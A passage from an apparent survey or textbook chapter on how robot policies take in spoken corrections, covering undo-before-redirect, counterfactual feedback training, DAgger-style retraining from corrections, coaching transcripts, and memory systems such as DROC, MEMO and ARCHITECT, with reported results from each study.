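A policy may also fail to carry out a suitable instruction because the instruction arrives at a bad moment. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast policy with a slow reasoning model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, which checks on the robot every so often. The policy plans movements in short batches called chunks. Fast-WAM, the policy used most in the paper, plans 32 steps at a time, carries out the first ten and then plans again.

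In one simulated test, the policy began with the wrong instruction. After three chunks, a script replaced it with the right one, as though a user had changed their mind. The test covered three tasks, each with three wrong instructions and five starting positions. The policy completed the corrected task in three of the 45 episodes (7%).

The new instruction was clear, but the policy had learned to follow it only from the states in which that task normally begins. After three chunks on another task, the hand may be on the wrong side of the table or holding the wrong object, and the training data has no examples of doing the new task from there.

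In the researchers' remedy, the robot undoes its movements before starting on the new instruction. It runs the movement commands it has carried out in reverse order and in the opposite direction, with the gripper open. If it moved two centimetres left and then one down, it now moves one up and then two right. This requires no extra training, and it also worked with a second policy.

| What changed after three chunks | Policy | Without undoing | With undoing |
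|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Fast-WAM | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| The task | Cosmos Policy | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The object to fetch | Fast-WAM | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| The object to fetch | Cosmos Policy | 0.47 | 1.00 |

A change of object ("the milk, not the butter") did less damage than a change of task, probably because fetching milk and fetching butter involve similar movements and end at the same basket.

Undoing works only if the robot can retrace its motion, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If our packing robot were holding the pen when the teacher said "no, the sponge first", it would open its gripper and drop the pen before moving back. If the pen were already in the bag, retracing the arm's path would not take the pen out.

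The robot also has to determine when to undo its motion. In another test, the policy again had the wrong instruction, but only the reasoning model received the user's request, so that model had to detect the error and write a new instruction. When the robot undid its motion at the first such rewrite, the two policies completed 0.96 and 1.00 of the tasks. When it waited until the model reported that it was doing the wrong task, they completed 0.56 and 0.76. However, some rewrites only put an indirect request into plainer words. With those requests, undoing at every rewrite discarded correct work and lowered success from 0.73 to 0.68. A robot that takes spoken corrections similarly has to distinguish a sentence that rejects what it has been doing from one that restates the request, and an opening "no" is a useful clue.

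### Teaching a policy to read feedback about motion

RoboThink's instruction channel cannot handle "push right, slightly" because that is not a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a feedback channel that specifies how the policy should move while doing the instructed task.

To create a need for such feedback, they added a drift to the simulated robot, a fixed offset on every movement command that might, for example, keep pulling the hand to the left. The reasoning model compares the movements the policy commanded with the ones that happened and estimates the drift in each direction. A template then turns the estimate into text, such as an instruction to push back moderately to the right. The policy receives only the template's text, not the model's own sentences, and no person takes part in giving the feedback.

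The policy has to learn what this text means. Let a be the movement that the policy planned and δ̂ the reasoning model's estimate of the drift. The researchers ran the policy on training tasks with various drifts and trained it to output

a − δ̂,

which is the original plan with the estimated drift subtracted. The trouble is that each recorded situation comes with only one piece of feedback. The policy could learn to produce the right movement from the picture alone and never use the text.

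Counterfactual feedback removes this shortcut. In half of the training samples, the researchers replace the text with a description of some other drift, δ̃, and change the target to a − δ̃. In another tenth, they use a statement that there is no feedback, and the target is simply a. Suppose the planned action a is to move three units forward. If the text describes a drift of one unit to the left, the target is three forward and one to the right, and if it describes a drift of one unit to the right, the target is three forward and one to the left. The picture is the same in both samples, so the policy can get both right only by using the text.

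This made a large difference in tests on nine tasks that the researchers had kept out of the feedback training. The drift was either the same in every episode ("constant") or drawn at random for each episode.

| Policy | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Feedback added to the instruction, no training | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Trained on an eighth of the data, without counterfactual feedback | 0.47 | 0.56 |
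| Trained on an eighth of the data, with counterfactual feedback | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained on all the data, with counterfactual feedback | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The effect of the text also depended on which part of the policy received it. Fast-WAM has one module that predicts how the scene will unfold and another that outputs movements. In an early version of the training, the policy improved when only the movement module received the text, but did no better than with no feedback when both modules did. With the finished system, success in the absence of drift fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.89, because the reasoning model sometimes reported a drift that wasn't there.

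The researchers also tried letting the reasoning model control the robot by itself. Under drift, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 0.78, close to RoboThink's 0.84, but its successful episodes typically took 2.1 minutes, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink. Letting the fast policy control movement saves time, provided that it can use the slower model's output.

A drift is a fault in the robot, so feedback about it contains no information about what the teacher wants. A policy that responds perfectly to "push right, slightly" has learned to compensate for a bad motor. Many motion corrections given by people also address faults in the robot and contain no information about what the teacher wants. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turn the person's sentence into a brief push added to an unmodified policy's movements. This push cannot supply a missing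 target or plan.

### Do policies heed what a correction says?

A policy without special training may react to the presence of a correction rather than its meaning. Zhang and colleagues added either feedback or its opposite to the instruction and compared how Fast-WAM's first planned chunk changed. Without that training, the policy's plan shifted in the same direction in both cases. In tests without drift, even a 38-word note with no content cut its success rate from 0.96 to 0.51.

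After the full training, the plan shifted in the direction that the feedback described and reversed when the feedback did. The agreement between the two directions was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement still depended on the wording. With a two-armed robot, it was 0.88 when the feedback named joints by function, such as "elbow", but only 0.36 when it used numbers, such as "left joint 3".

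Park and colleagues' experiment with reversed corrections, published in October 2026, found a similar problem in VLAs. They tested the three general VLAs described earlier and two that other researchers had designed to follow instructions more reliably. The five models made 684 failed attempts at four simulated tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel. For each failure, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro used the video and a timeline of the gripper's actions to write a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand. All could be carried out, and 44 identified the cause of the failure.

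Gemini then reversed every part of the correction that the robot could act on. Advice to move further right and line up with the spoon's handle before closing the gripper became advice to move further left and line up with the spoon's bowl after opening the gripper. The robot started again from the same position, with either the original or the reversed correction added to its instruction. In a further test, the researchers added a neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction as written and make sure to succeed.

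| Second attempt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| New random seed, no added sentence | 20.9% |
| Same seed, neutral sentence | 19.7% |
| Same seed, correction | 10.2% |
| Same seed, reversed correction | 8.2% |

When the researchers repeated the correction runs with the new seed, corrections recovered 10.8% of failures and reversed corrections recovered 10.5%, so reusing the failed seed explains almost none of the gap.

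The neutral sentence recovered nearly one failure in five without offering any advice, whereas an empty note harmed Fast-WAM. These results are compatible because a disturbance could only help in the VLA experiment, where every run had already failed, but could do little except harm to Fast-WAM, which had been succeeding almost every time. The policies and the lengths of the notes also differed.

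The corrections in this experiment arrived before the second attempt began, which is not how people usually correct a robot. So Park and colleagues also had a smaller vision-language model watch the robot and add a correction whenever it detected a failure. Average success for the three general VLAs went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When the smaller model supplied a new instruction at every check, success fell to 56.5%. Some of those instructions may have been wrong, so this test is harder to interpret than the one with reversed corrections.

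Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot gets the accurate correction or the reversed one. If the robot then succeeds, Bayes' rule and the rates in the table give a chance of 10.2 / (10.2 + 8.2), or about 0.55, that it got the accurate correction. If it fails, the chance is about 0.49. An observer who sees only the outcome can do little better than guess which correction the robot received, and so should not take a recovery as a sign that the robot understood.

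Responding to a correction does not guarantee recovery either. After the further training on movement descriptions, the typical difference between the VLAs' paths under a correction and under its reverse grew from 0.21 to 1.74 centimetres. But corrections recovered 12.1% of the retrained models' failures, compared with 14.4% for a new seed and 9.6% for reversed corrections. A robot may move the right way and still fail because it misses its grip.

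These models had also learned to follow only a narrow range of instructions. When told to grasp a carrot by its green end or its orange end, they used the specified end in 35.3% of successful runs, compared with the about 50% expected if they had ignored the instruction. Most descriptions in their training data mentioned a direction of movement, but few mentioned part of an object. A policy may therefore follow "further left" but not "by the handle", even though a person would understand both.

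A robot can also fail because of how an instruction is worded, even when the instruction is clear. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, point out that instructions with nearly the same meaning can make a VLA behave very differently. They used software to try 16 rewordings of a series of step descriptions, kept the ones that worked best on the robot, and trained a second model to produce similar sentences. In familiar settings, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65% on a real arm without changing the VLA. In unfamiliar settings, the new sentences sometimes did worse than the original instruction, so they added a check that keeps the original unless the system confidently predicts an improvement. Rewording also can't make a robot pour from a cup if it has only learned to pick things up and put them down.

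Suppose the teacher says "no, the sponge first", the robot fumbles, and the teacher tries "get the sponge" and then "sponge, then pen". The three sentences probably express one intention, repeated because the robot could not act on it. If the robot counted them as independent evidence, it would become too sure of its interpretation. It might also abandon a correct interpretation if it took its own failure as a sign that it had misread the first sentence.

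## How are corrections used to retrain a policy?

If a spoken correction only redirects the robot's current movement, the robot will make the same mistake later and the teacher will have to correct it again. Engineers can avoid this by adding corrections to the policy's training data. Most methods for doing so build on the DAgger algorithm, short for dataset aggregation.

### Labelling the states that the robot reaches

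Demonstrations mostly show competent work. A robot that has copied them may still grip the sponge slightly off-centre, which puts it in a situation that its teacher never got into. Its next movement is then partly a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from anything in the recordings. DAgger supplies the missing examples:

1. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy.
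3. An expert goes through the states the robot reached and labels each one with the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these labelled states to the original data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is hard for people. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how people control their own movements, using what they see and feel as they move. Someone looking at a recording has no such feedback and finds it hard to specify what the arm should have done.

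In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the person watches the robot, takes control when they think it is going wrong, and hands control back afterwards. Their movements while in control become the new labels. This is easier, but only the states in which the person chose to step in get labels, so a mistake they missed or tolerated adds nothing to the data.

Taking control still requires equipment and practice. For their bag-packing robot, Shi and colleagues applied human-gated DAgger to the high-level policy, whose "actions" are sentences. To correct a four-second step, a person supplies one sentence instead of 2,800 joint positions (14 joints, each recorded 50 times a second).

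### Two policies trained on narrated demonstrations

The robot's original training data consists of triples (o, a, l), where o is what the robot observed, a is the action the operator took and l is the sentence that described the current step. The low-level policy π_L learns to reproduce the action from the observation and the sentence. Its loss is the average distance between its own action and the operator's:

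L_low = E[ distance(π_L(o, l), a) ].

The high-level policy π_H learns to predict the sentence from recent observations:

L_high = E[ −log π_H(l | recent observations) ].

The high-level policy receives images from up to four moments, spaced a second apart, because several sentences can fit a single image. When the robot is holding a scoop near a food container, for example, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" are both reasonable. The policy outputs a list of numbers that represents a meaning, and the system picks the sentence in the dataset whose numbers are closest, rather than composing a new one.

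To get the sentences, researchers have usually paid people to watch recordings and mark where each skill starts and ends, which is slow when a recording contains dozens of skills. Shi and colleagues instead had the operator mark the steps while doing the task, by holding down a foot pedal and naming each one aloud. Speech recognition software transcribed the audio, and a program aligned the text with the recorded movement. For bag packing, this produced 1,170 recordings with 41,517 labelled segments and 1,054 different sentences.

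Operators pressed the second pedal when they were about to correct a mistake. For example, an operator who dropped the sponge would press the pedal, say "pick up the sponge again" and do so. The recovery is worth learning, but a policy trained on the whole sequence might also learn to drop the sponge. The researchers therefore used the pedal presses to find the segment just before each correction and discard it.

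They tested this filtering on a flat policy, which has no high-level layer. The policy got one item into the bag in 25% of trials when trained on the filtered data, compared with 10% when trained on all the data. For two items, the rates were 0% with the filtered data and 5% with all the data. Filtering is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it, because each figure comes from 20 trials and the differences are only three trials in favor of filtering and one against.

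Operators and robots make different mistakes, so recoveries from the operators' mistakes were not enough for training. The researchers also ran partly trained policies, watched for moments when an operator wished they could give the robot an instruction, such as "adjust the gripper slightly", and recorded demonstrations of those adjustments. The low-level policy can follow "move to the left" only because someone had already steered the robot through that movement and named it.

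### Overriding and then retraining the high-level policy

When the robot works by itself, π_H picks its most probable sentence every four seconds, and a person's correction temporarily overrides that choice. The system saves each correction with the observations that led up to it, including the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. These pairs form the correction dataset, which contains no actions because nobody demonstrated any. The arm's movements after a correction are only the low-level policy's attempt to carry it out.

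The researchers then continued training the high-level policy on both the original data and the correction dataset, with the same loss as before. They left the low-level policy unchanged. They repeated the cycle of collecting corrections and retraining two or three times per task. For bag packing, the corrections came to 2,028 segments, about 5% as many as in the original data.

The robot was tested on packing the bag, scooping ingredients such as almonds and M&M's into a bag to make trail mix, and wiping 12 sticky gummy bears off a plate. In Shi and colleagues' summary, success rose from 15% to 50% with live corrections, and to 45% after retraining, with nobody speaking. The table lists the gains for each task in percentage points, which vary between the stages of a task.

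| Task | Success before any corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 65% (one item), 20% (two), 0% (three) | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix | 55% (one ingredient), 35% (two), 20% (three) | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Plate cleaning | 85% (plate and sponge ready), 60% (gummy bears removed) | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Shi and colleagues report that retraining raised success at each stage by 20% on average. In bag packing and plate cleaning, the retrained robot performed almost as well as it had with a person correcting it. In trail mix, retraining recovered about half of the benefit of live corrections. Even with live corrections, the robot often failed because the low-level policy could not always carry out a suitable instruction, and more spoken corrections to the high-level policy would not have fixed this.

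The same operators recorded the demonstrations and gave the corrections. They probably knew which phrases the robot could follow, and someone new to the robot might do worse.

The original training data included corrections, but before retraining the high-level policy rarely used them and mostly issued ordinary steps, such as picking up the next item. After retraining, it sent the low-level policy instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. On the plate task, it began to issue instructions for particular areas, such as the right or the bottom, and the sponge covered more of the plate.

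Four comparisons indicate which parts of the design mattered:

- A script that always issued the best sequence of steps the researchers had observed did up to 30 points worse than the policy before retraining.
- GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, performed poorly as the high-level policy. It told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.
- Replacing each sentence with an arbitrary code number made the high-level policy worse, probably because it could no longer treat similar sentences alike.
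- The flat policy got one item into the bag in 25% of trials and never managed two or three, though it did slightly better than the two-layer robot on the first trail mix ingredient.

The script had a good list of steps in a good order, but it still performed worse than a policy that could look at the scene and repeat a step that had gone wrong. So a large part of the high-level policy's job is to detect failures, and the corrections may have helped mainly with that. The experiment did not include a policy retrained on an equal number of extra narrated steps, so it does not show whether corrections taught the robot more than further narration would have.

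### Learning when people speak, but not why

This training treats every correction as the right next step in the state where the person said it. That can be false, because the teacher may have misread the robot's movement or may have been talking about a later step or the next bag. The correction also has to be something the low-level policy can carry out, so a comment like "that's not trash", which Hi Robot can interpret, would be of little use as a label here.

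Even when every correction is right, the loss limits what the policy can learn from it. The loss is lowest when the policy's probability for each sentence matches how often people say that sentence in such a situation. In terms of the teachers' plans, it learns

P(sentence | observation) = Σ P(sentence | plan, observation) × P(plan | observation),

where the sum runs over all the plans that teachers might have. The Bayesian calculation for "no, the sponge first" kept the plans apart and worked out which one the teacher probably had. The retrained policy learns only the total.

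Suppose teachers have different preferences, and in one scene they say "the sponge first" in 60 corrections and "the pen first" in 40. The retrained policy will give the sponge sentence a probability of about 0.6. It then picks the most probable sentence, so it packs the sponge first for everyone, including the teachers who asked for the pen. Its input doesn't identify the teacher or include their earlier requests.

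The policy has learned when a person would say something, which is sometimes nearly as useful as learning why. People say "wiggle" when an object has caught on the bag, and the camera image shows this. A policy that outputs "wiggle" for similar images will usually be right, even with a new bag. But a teacher's reason for wanting the sponge in first may not be visible in an image taken before packing starts. If a roomy box replaces the bag, the policy cannot determine whether the order still matters. It will still output the instruction to pack the sponge first if the box looks enough like the bag, and otherwise its behaviour is hard to predict.

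This also makes it risky to treat the retrained policy's sentences as a description of the task. The dataset stores "the sponge first" and "wiggle" in the same format, although "wiggle" is only a way to fix a snag.

### Rewriting the robot's movements

A robot without a high-level policy has no part that can be trained directly on a sentence, so its engineers have to turn the correction into movements. Liu and colleagues' OLAF system does this with a large language model. The user watches the robot, presses a button to stop it and types what it should have done, such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."

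People typically take one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react. OLAF therefore treats the movements just before the stop as faulty and the earlier ones as fine. It gives the language model the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of small candidate movements, each along or around one axis. The model picks the candidate that best fits the correction. OLAF then adds that movement to the robot's action at every moment in the faulty window and retrains the policy on the edited recording and the old data.

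In one of their examples, the robot has to grasp a nut, and the correction is "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The gripper is at (21, 3, 90) and the nut is at (−11, 13, 83), so they are 32 units apart along the first axis, 10 along the second and 7 along the third. The candidate moves include 20 units either way along each axis, so the sensible choice is −20 along the first.

Shi and colleagues' pedals let them discard the movement before a correction, but OLAF keeps that movement and changes it. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches the robot to avoid the mistake, whereas an ordinary takeover teaches it only how to recover after making it. They tested OLAF on four simulated tasks and two real ones, with a single round of corrections. Success rose by 20.0% on average, and by 17.8% when users gave only verbal corrections.

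The method also accounts for cases where "move to the left" is bad advice because the target is on the right. The policy never receives the sentence itself. It learns to move left in situations that look like the one where the person gave the correction, so it may in effect learn to move towards a target such as the tomato sauce.

But the translation discards most of a task correction. "No, the sponge first" would become a second or two of movement towards the sponge. Nothing in the edited recording would show that the correction was about order, or that the pen should follow. A policy trained on enough such recordings might learn to pick up the sponge first, but only as a habit of movement in familiar scenes. The language model also has to guess what the person meant, and training treats its guess as correct.

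### Correcting with a vocabulary of movements

*RT-H*, in which a person corrects the phrase that names the robot's next movement, falls between these two designs. A program generates the more than 2,500 phrases by measuring how the arm, base and gripper are moving and naming the largest changes, for example "move arm forward and close gripper". The researchers had found that people who labelled recordings afterwards often misplaced the transitions between skills, or misjudged a direction because of the camera angle.

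With this vocabulary, a person can correct the path or the grip but cannot say "the sponge first". They would have to steer the arm to the sponge one phrase at a time, and the data would contain only those directions.

The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, and kept only episodes that ended in success. They then retrained the part of the model that chooses which phrase the robot carries out. The average success rate rose from 40% to 63%. When a person corrected it live, the robot succeeded almost every time, so most of its errors came from choosing phrases rather than carrying them out.

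They also tried training on the movements the robot had made during the corrected episodes, but this cut the gain from 23 points to 9. Some of those movements were poor attempts to follow the phrases, so the robot was partly learning to repeat its own mistakes. This result supports Shi and colleagues' decision to freeze the low-level policy.

For comparison, the researchers retrained an older model, RT-2, on the same number of episodes in which a person took over and steered the arm. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that there was too little data and that the person's movements differed too much from those in the original training. The comparison suggests that spoken corrections work better than steering when corrections are scarce, but the two robots started with different success rates, and the researchers ran only one round of corrections. More data or further rounds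 might have improved the results from steering.

One task got worse after retraining with phrases. When putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl, the robot usually grasped the packet but then kept choosing "close gripper" instead of continuing. The researchers suspect that this phrase was slightly too common among the corrections. A person says "close gripper" because the robot is not yet holding the packet. Once it is, that reason is gone, but the image has barely changed, so a policy that has learned when people say the phrase but not why will keep choosing it.

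### Training on coaching transcripts

In coaching, a person talks the robot through a whole task one step at a time while it acts, instead of correcting only the steps that go wrong. This works only if the robot can follow instructions for a task it has never done, which older VLAs mostly could not do. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that can.

One task in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's April announcement of the model, was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers had not collected any demonstrations of this task. When the robot was given only the overall request, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

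After several coached attempts, Ai and colleagues used the transcripts to train a high-level policy. This policy receives the robot's observations, the overall task and the steps it has already issued, and it outputs the next step. They report that the trained policy roughly matched live coaching on five tasks that were new to the robot, and nobody had to steer the arm at any point.

The robot had already learned something about air fryers before it was coached. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two episodes in which a robot closed one, along with some related recordings from a public dataset. The model had also learned from images and text on the web. The coaching added the sequence of opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. This is fairly direct evidence that the robot can learn the order of steps from speech, because it could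 already do most of the individual movements but could not finish the job from the overall request.

The evidence concerns coaching, though, and a coach names each step whether or not the robot would have got it wrong. "Open the air fryer" is an instruction given a few seconds in advance. The transcripts may also include corrections, since a coach has to respond when the robot misses its grip, but the results do not separate corrections from instructions.

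Shi and colleagues' high-level policy receives only the last few seconds of observations, so it can learn the order of steps only if the scene shows what the robot has already done, as it usually does when the bag is transparent. A policy that also receives a list of its past instructions can learn sequences in which two stages look the same. Both policies learn which instruction comes next, but the transcript they learn from may not include the coach's reasons.

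### Replacing the human coach with a model

A person still has to stand beside the robot and talk. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, in place of the person in a simulated kitchen. Its main policy is a world action model, which predicts how the scene will look as well as how to move.

Tao and colleagues first looked at how robots fail at long tasks. Their world action model succeeded at 79.2% of single-skill tasks and a vision-language-action model (VLA) at 86.2%, but both often stalled partway through longer tasks. The researchers resumed the policies from 500 stalled states, giving them either the original request or the correct next step instead. With the correct step, the robots completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. A missing next step therefore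 explained some stalls, but in most cases the robots still failed to complete the subgoal when given the correct step.

The content of the instruction mattered. Rewording the original request had almost no effect, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task. Park and colleagues' VLAs, by contrast, did about as well with reversed corrections as with accurate ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Tao and colleagues phrased each step exactly like the single-skill instructions the policies had trained on.

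For each task, the model gets an ordered list of steps, and at regular intervals it uses the camera images to pick the first step that is not yet done. The researchers kept the coached attempts that succeeded, replaced the step sentences in those recordings with the original request, and retrained the policy on them. They updated only the part that predicts how the scene will unfold and froze the part that produces movements. The retrained policy then worked from the request alone. The table gives its success on 18 long tasks in kitchens it had not seen.

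| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 47.4% |
| Before retraining, with the model naming steps live | 41.9% |
| Retrained on human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Retrained on its own uncoached successes | 51.9% |
| Retrained on coached successes (model sees camera images) | 56.8% |
| Retrained on coached successes (model reads a description of the simulator's state) | 59.3% |
| The same, but keeping the step sentences in the recordings | 51.7% |

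The 56.8% figure is the better guide to what a real robot could achieve, since a robot in a real kitchen would not have an exact description of the kitchen's state.

Live coaching lowered overall success to 41.9%, even though it rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy had failed by itself. Those rescues alone should have added about 15 points, so the robot must have failed about two in five of the episodes it had previously completed. Some of these failures are chance, because a policy can fail on a second try at something it managed once. But the model also chose an instruction at every interval, 43 times per episode on average, whether or not anything was wrong. A person who speaks up only when they see a problem would disturb the robot less.

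The researchers avoided this problem by retraining only on successful attempts. A third of these started from positions where the policy failed without coaching, so they contained behaviour it could not have learned from its own successes. The policy improved most on tasks where coaching had produced the most successes from such positions.

This selection relaxes the assumption in the bag-packing robot's training that every sentence is right, because a bad sentence will usually lead to a failed attempt, which the researchers discard. But they can discard failures only because the simulator has a test for success, which checks the final state of the kitchen. If a teacher wanted the sponge in first and the robot packed the pen first, both items would still end up in the bag, and a test of the final state would count the attempt as a success. The policy would then train on the order the teacher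 had objected to.

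## Can a robot keep a correction as knowledge for other tasks?

Some systems store a correction without retraining the robot's neural network. A language model turns the correction into a written rule, a number or a piece of code, which the robot looks up when a similar task comes along. Researchers can then read how the correction was interpreted, which they cannot do when retraining spreads it across the network's weights. They can also test the stored correction with another object or in another scene, where success is better evidence that it matches the teacher's intent than success on the original task.

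Even within one task, repeating a correction can cause failures. Kwon and colleagues store each correction as a brief push, without the conditions that called for it, and replay it on later attempts. They replayed one correction, a push forward and down lasting a fifth of a second, in all 50 episodes of a task in which a simulated robot puts a mug in a microwave. It turned five of the nine failures into successes but made eight of the 41 successes fail.

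### Writing the lesson down

DROC, the system that Zha and colleagues built in 2023, is a common point of comparison for later work. In DROC, the language model GPT-4 breaks an instruction into steps and writes code for each one. When a person interrupts, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 decides whether the correction concerns the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a skill ("Move a little bit to the right").
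2. If it concerns the plan, GPT-4 writes a new plan. If it concerns a skill, GPT-4 first works out how much of the recent history the words depend on, since "keep going" makes sense only in light of the last movement. It then writes new code.
3. Once the step or plan is complete, GPT-4 goes through the exchange and extracts whatever could help with similar tasks. From a plan, this might be a user's preference or the fact that the robot has one arm. From a skill, it might be where to grip a handle and how far to pull.
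4. When a new task arrives, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with similar descriptions. The system then compares images of the objects and retrieves the closest match.

The images matter because the same words can require different movements. To "open the bottom drawer", the robot needs one grip for a horizontal handle and another for a knob. It has to flip an upright cup before hanging it on a rack, but not one that is already upside down.

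Zha and colleagues tested skills on five tabletop tasks, with three rounds each, and changed the objects or their positions between rounds. In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, a system that treats every correction as a new instruction and stores none of them. After two rounds, DROC needed few or none. The researchers attribute the first-round advantage to better handling of corrections, so the later decline is better evidence of memory. However, three of the researchers gave all the corrections. A stored pulling distance is also weak evidence of what a teacher wanted.

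Their tests of plans relate more directly to what the teacher intends. In each of seven scenarios, a person corrected the robot on one task and the researchers then gave it a different one. For example, a correction about where to put scissors became the rule that the user wants stationery in the white drawer, and the new task was to clean the table. The comparison system saved the old plans without extracting rules from them.

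| What the correction was about | Corrections on the new task, DROC | Corrections on the new task, saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Generalizing from scissors to stationery required GPT-4 to guess what the person meant, and its guesses reduced the number of corrections needed in every category. But each scenario had only three trials, and the researchers had chosen pairs of tasks in which the lesson from one applied to the other. With such pairs, a rule that was too narrow would have led to extra corrections, but one that was too broad usually would not have.

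### Pooling corrections from many people

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, which combines corrections from many people and tasks. A language model first rewrites each correction to remove details that fit only one scene. If someone gives exact coordinates for grabbing a door handle, the stored note might be "move to the door handle". The model also looks for broader advice, so a complaint that the robot hit the table can become a note about keeping a safe height above it.

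MEMO files most notes under the action and the objects involved. For each new step, it scores them by

r = (λ₁ · similarity of the actions + λ₂ · similarity of the objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each similarity counts. A note about opening a toaster can therefore come up when the robot has to open an oven. MEMO also saves code that worked, with fixed numbers replaced by parameters such as the position of a handle. Between sessions, the language model merges notes filed under the same action and objects, and discards any that conflict with the working code.

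Twenty people watched a simulated robot attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 corrections. The researchers then tested the system on five new tasks, such as closing a bottle, without further corrections. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best system. The paper reports two different success rates, 28% and 40%, for a version of DROC supplied with the same feedback.

When the robot had to pour from a can, it succeeded every time with merged notes. Without merging, it succeeded only 40% of the time because it retrieved advice unrelated to pouring. Several of the alternatives did better than 40%. *Decision Context* (2026), which concerns software agents, also warns that a rule applied to the wrong case can leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory.

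The researchers then used the notes from simulation on a real arm, and allowed up to five new corrections per attempt.

| System | Success | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 84% | 2.2 |
| Version of DROC | 60% | 2.76 |

These results show that advice about opening, gripping and pouring can carry over to new objects and from simulation to a real robot. Most people would agree on such advice, so pooling it makes sense, but pooling personal wishes is riskier. For example, one teacher might say "no, the sponge first" when the saved code, from someone else's session, packs the pen first. The merging step might then discard the correction because it conflicts with code that worked.

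*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem with a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might hold for that session, that user, similar users or everyone, and a wrong choice can apply one person's preference to other people's software.

### From a cup to a box of pasta

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's corrections on one task would help the robot with another. In their system, ARCHITECT, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program that controls the robot. After a correction, it also writes a "skill", a short document that covers when to use the lesson, sample code and things to watch for. Before the model writes the next program, the system gives it every stored skill, without having to select the relevant ones.

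Six people each worked with the robot on two tasks: placing a cup upright on a table and placing a box of pasta upright on a shelf. Each person went through six conditions, which differed in whether they could correct the robot and whether it had stored skills. Skills from the earlier task reduced the average number of corrections per trial from 4.67 to 0.83, and three people did not have to give any. When people could not correct the robot on the pasta task, it failed for all six if it had no stored skills but succeeded for four if it had skills from the cup task.

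The robot had to handle a new object and a new surface, and its failures without stored skills show that Claude's general knowledge was not enough. But the study was small, and the researchers chose tasks that tend to go wrong in similar ways, such as a slipping grip or a toppled object.

The number of corrections also seemed to matter. The robot failed the pasta task for two of the three people who had corrected it only once on the cup task, but succeeded for all three who had corrected it more. Chen and colleagues point out that the robot sometimes grasped successfully by luck, so nobody corrected it and it had no grasping skill to reuse.

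One of their stored skills shows how broadly a language model may generalize a correction. A person said the robot should keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, and should not let go while the box was high enough to fall. Claude turned this into a skill for placing any object on a "shelf, table, tray, etc." when the height of the surface is uncertain. The robot lowers the object until it meets about five newtons of resistance, then lets go.

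The person never mentioned tables, trays or newtons, but they did say that the box might fall, and this reason applies to most objects and surfaces, though not all. If the robot were putting a figurine on an iced cake, it would press too hard, with roughly the weight of half a kilogram. The skill recommends slightly more force for soft surfaces, which would make this problem worse.

### What to store from "grasp the cup from the top"

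Chen and colleagues give "grasp the cup from the top" as an example of a correction. Suppose the robot hears this after reaching for the side of a cup on a shelf. It could store at least four rules, all of which would produce a top grasp if the original task were repeated. Testing the robot in two new scenes can show which rule it stored.

| Grasp from the top when picking up... | A different cup, on a table | A bottle, on the same shelf |
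|---|---|---|
| this cup | Any grasp | Any grasp |
| any cup | From the top | Any grasp |
| any upright object | From the top | From the top |
| anything on this shelf | Any grasp | From the top |

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the situations to which a correction should apply its "reach". In the paper's example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says "Not there." The person could be objecting to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge, and the robot can't tell which until one of them moves.

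Their simulated robot starts with about 1,800 possible rules and adjusts their weights each time it learns whether an action was acceptable. It multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the answer and by 0.05 if it did not, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

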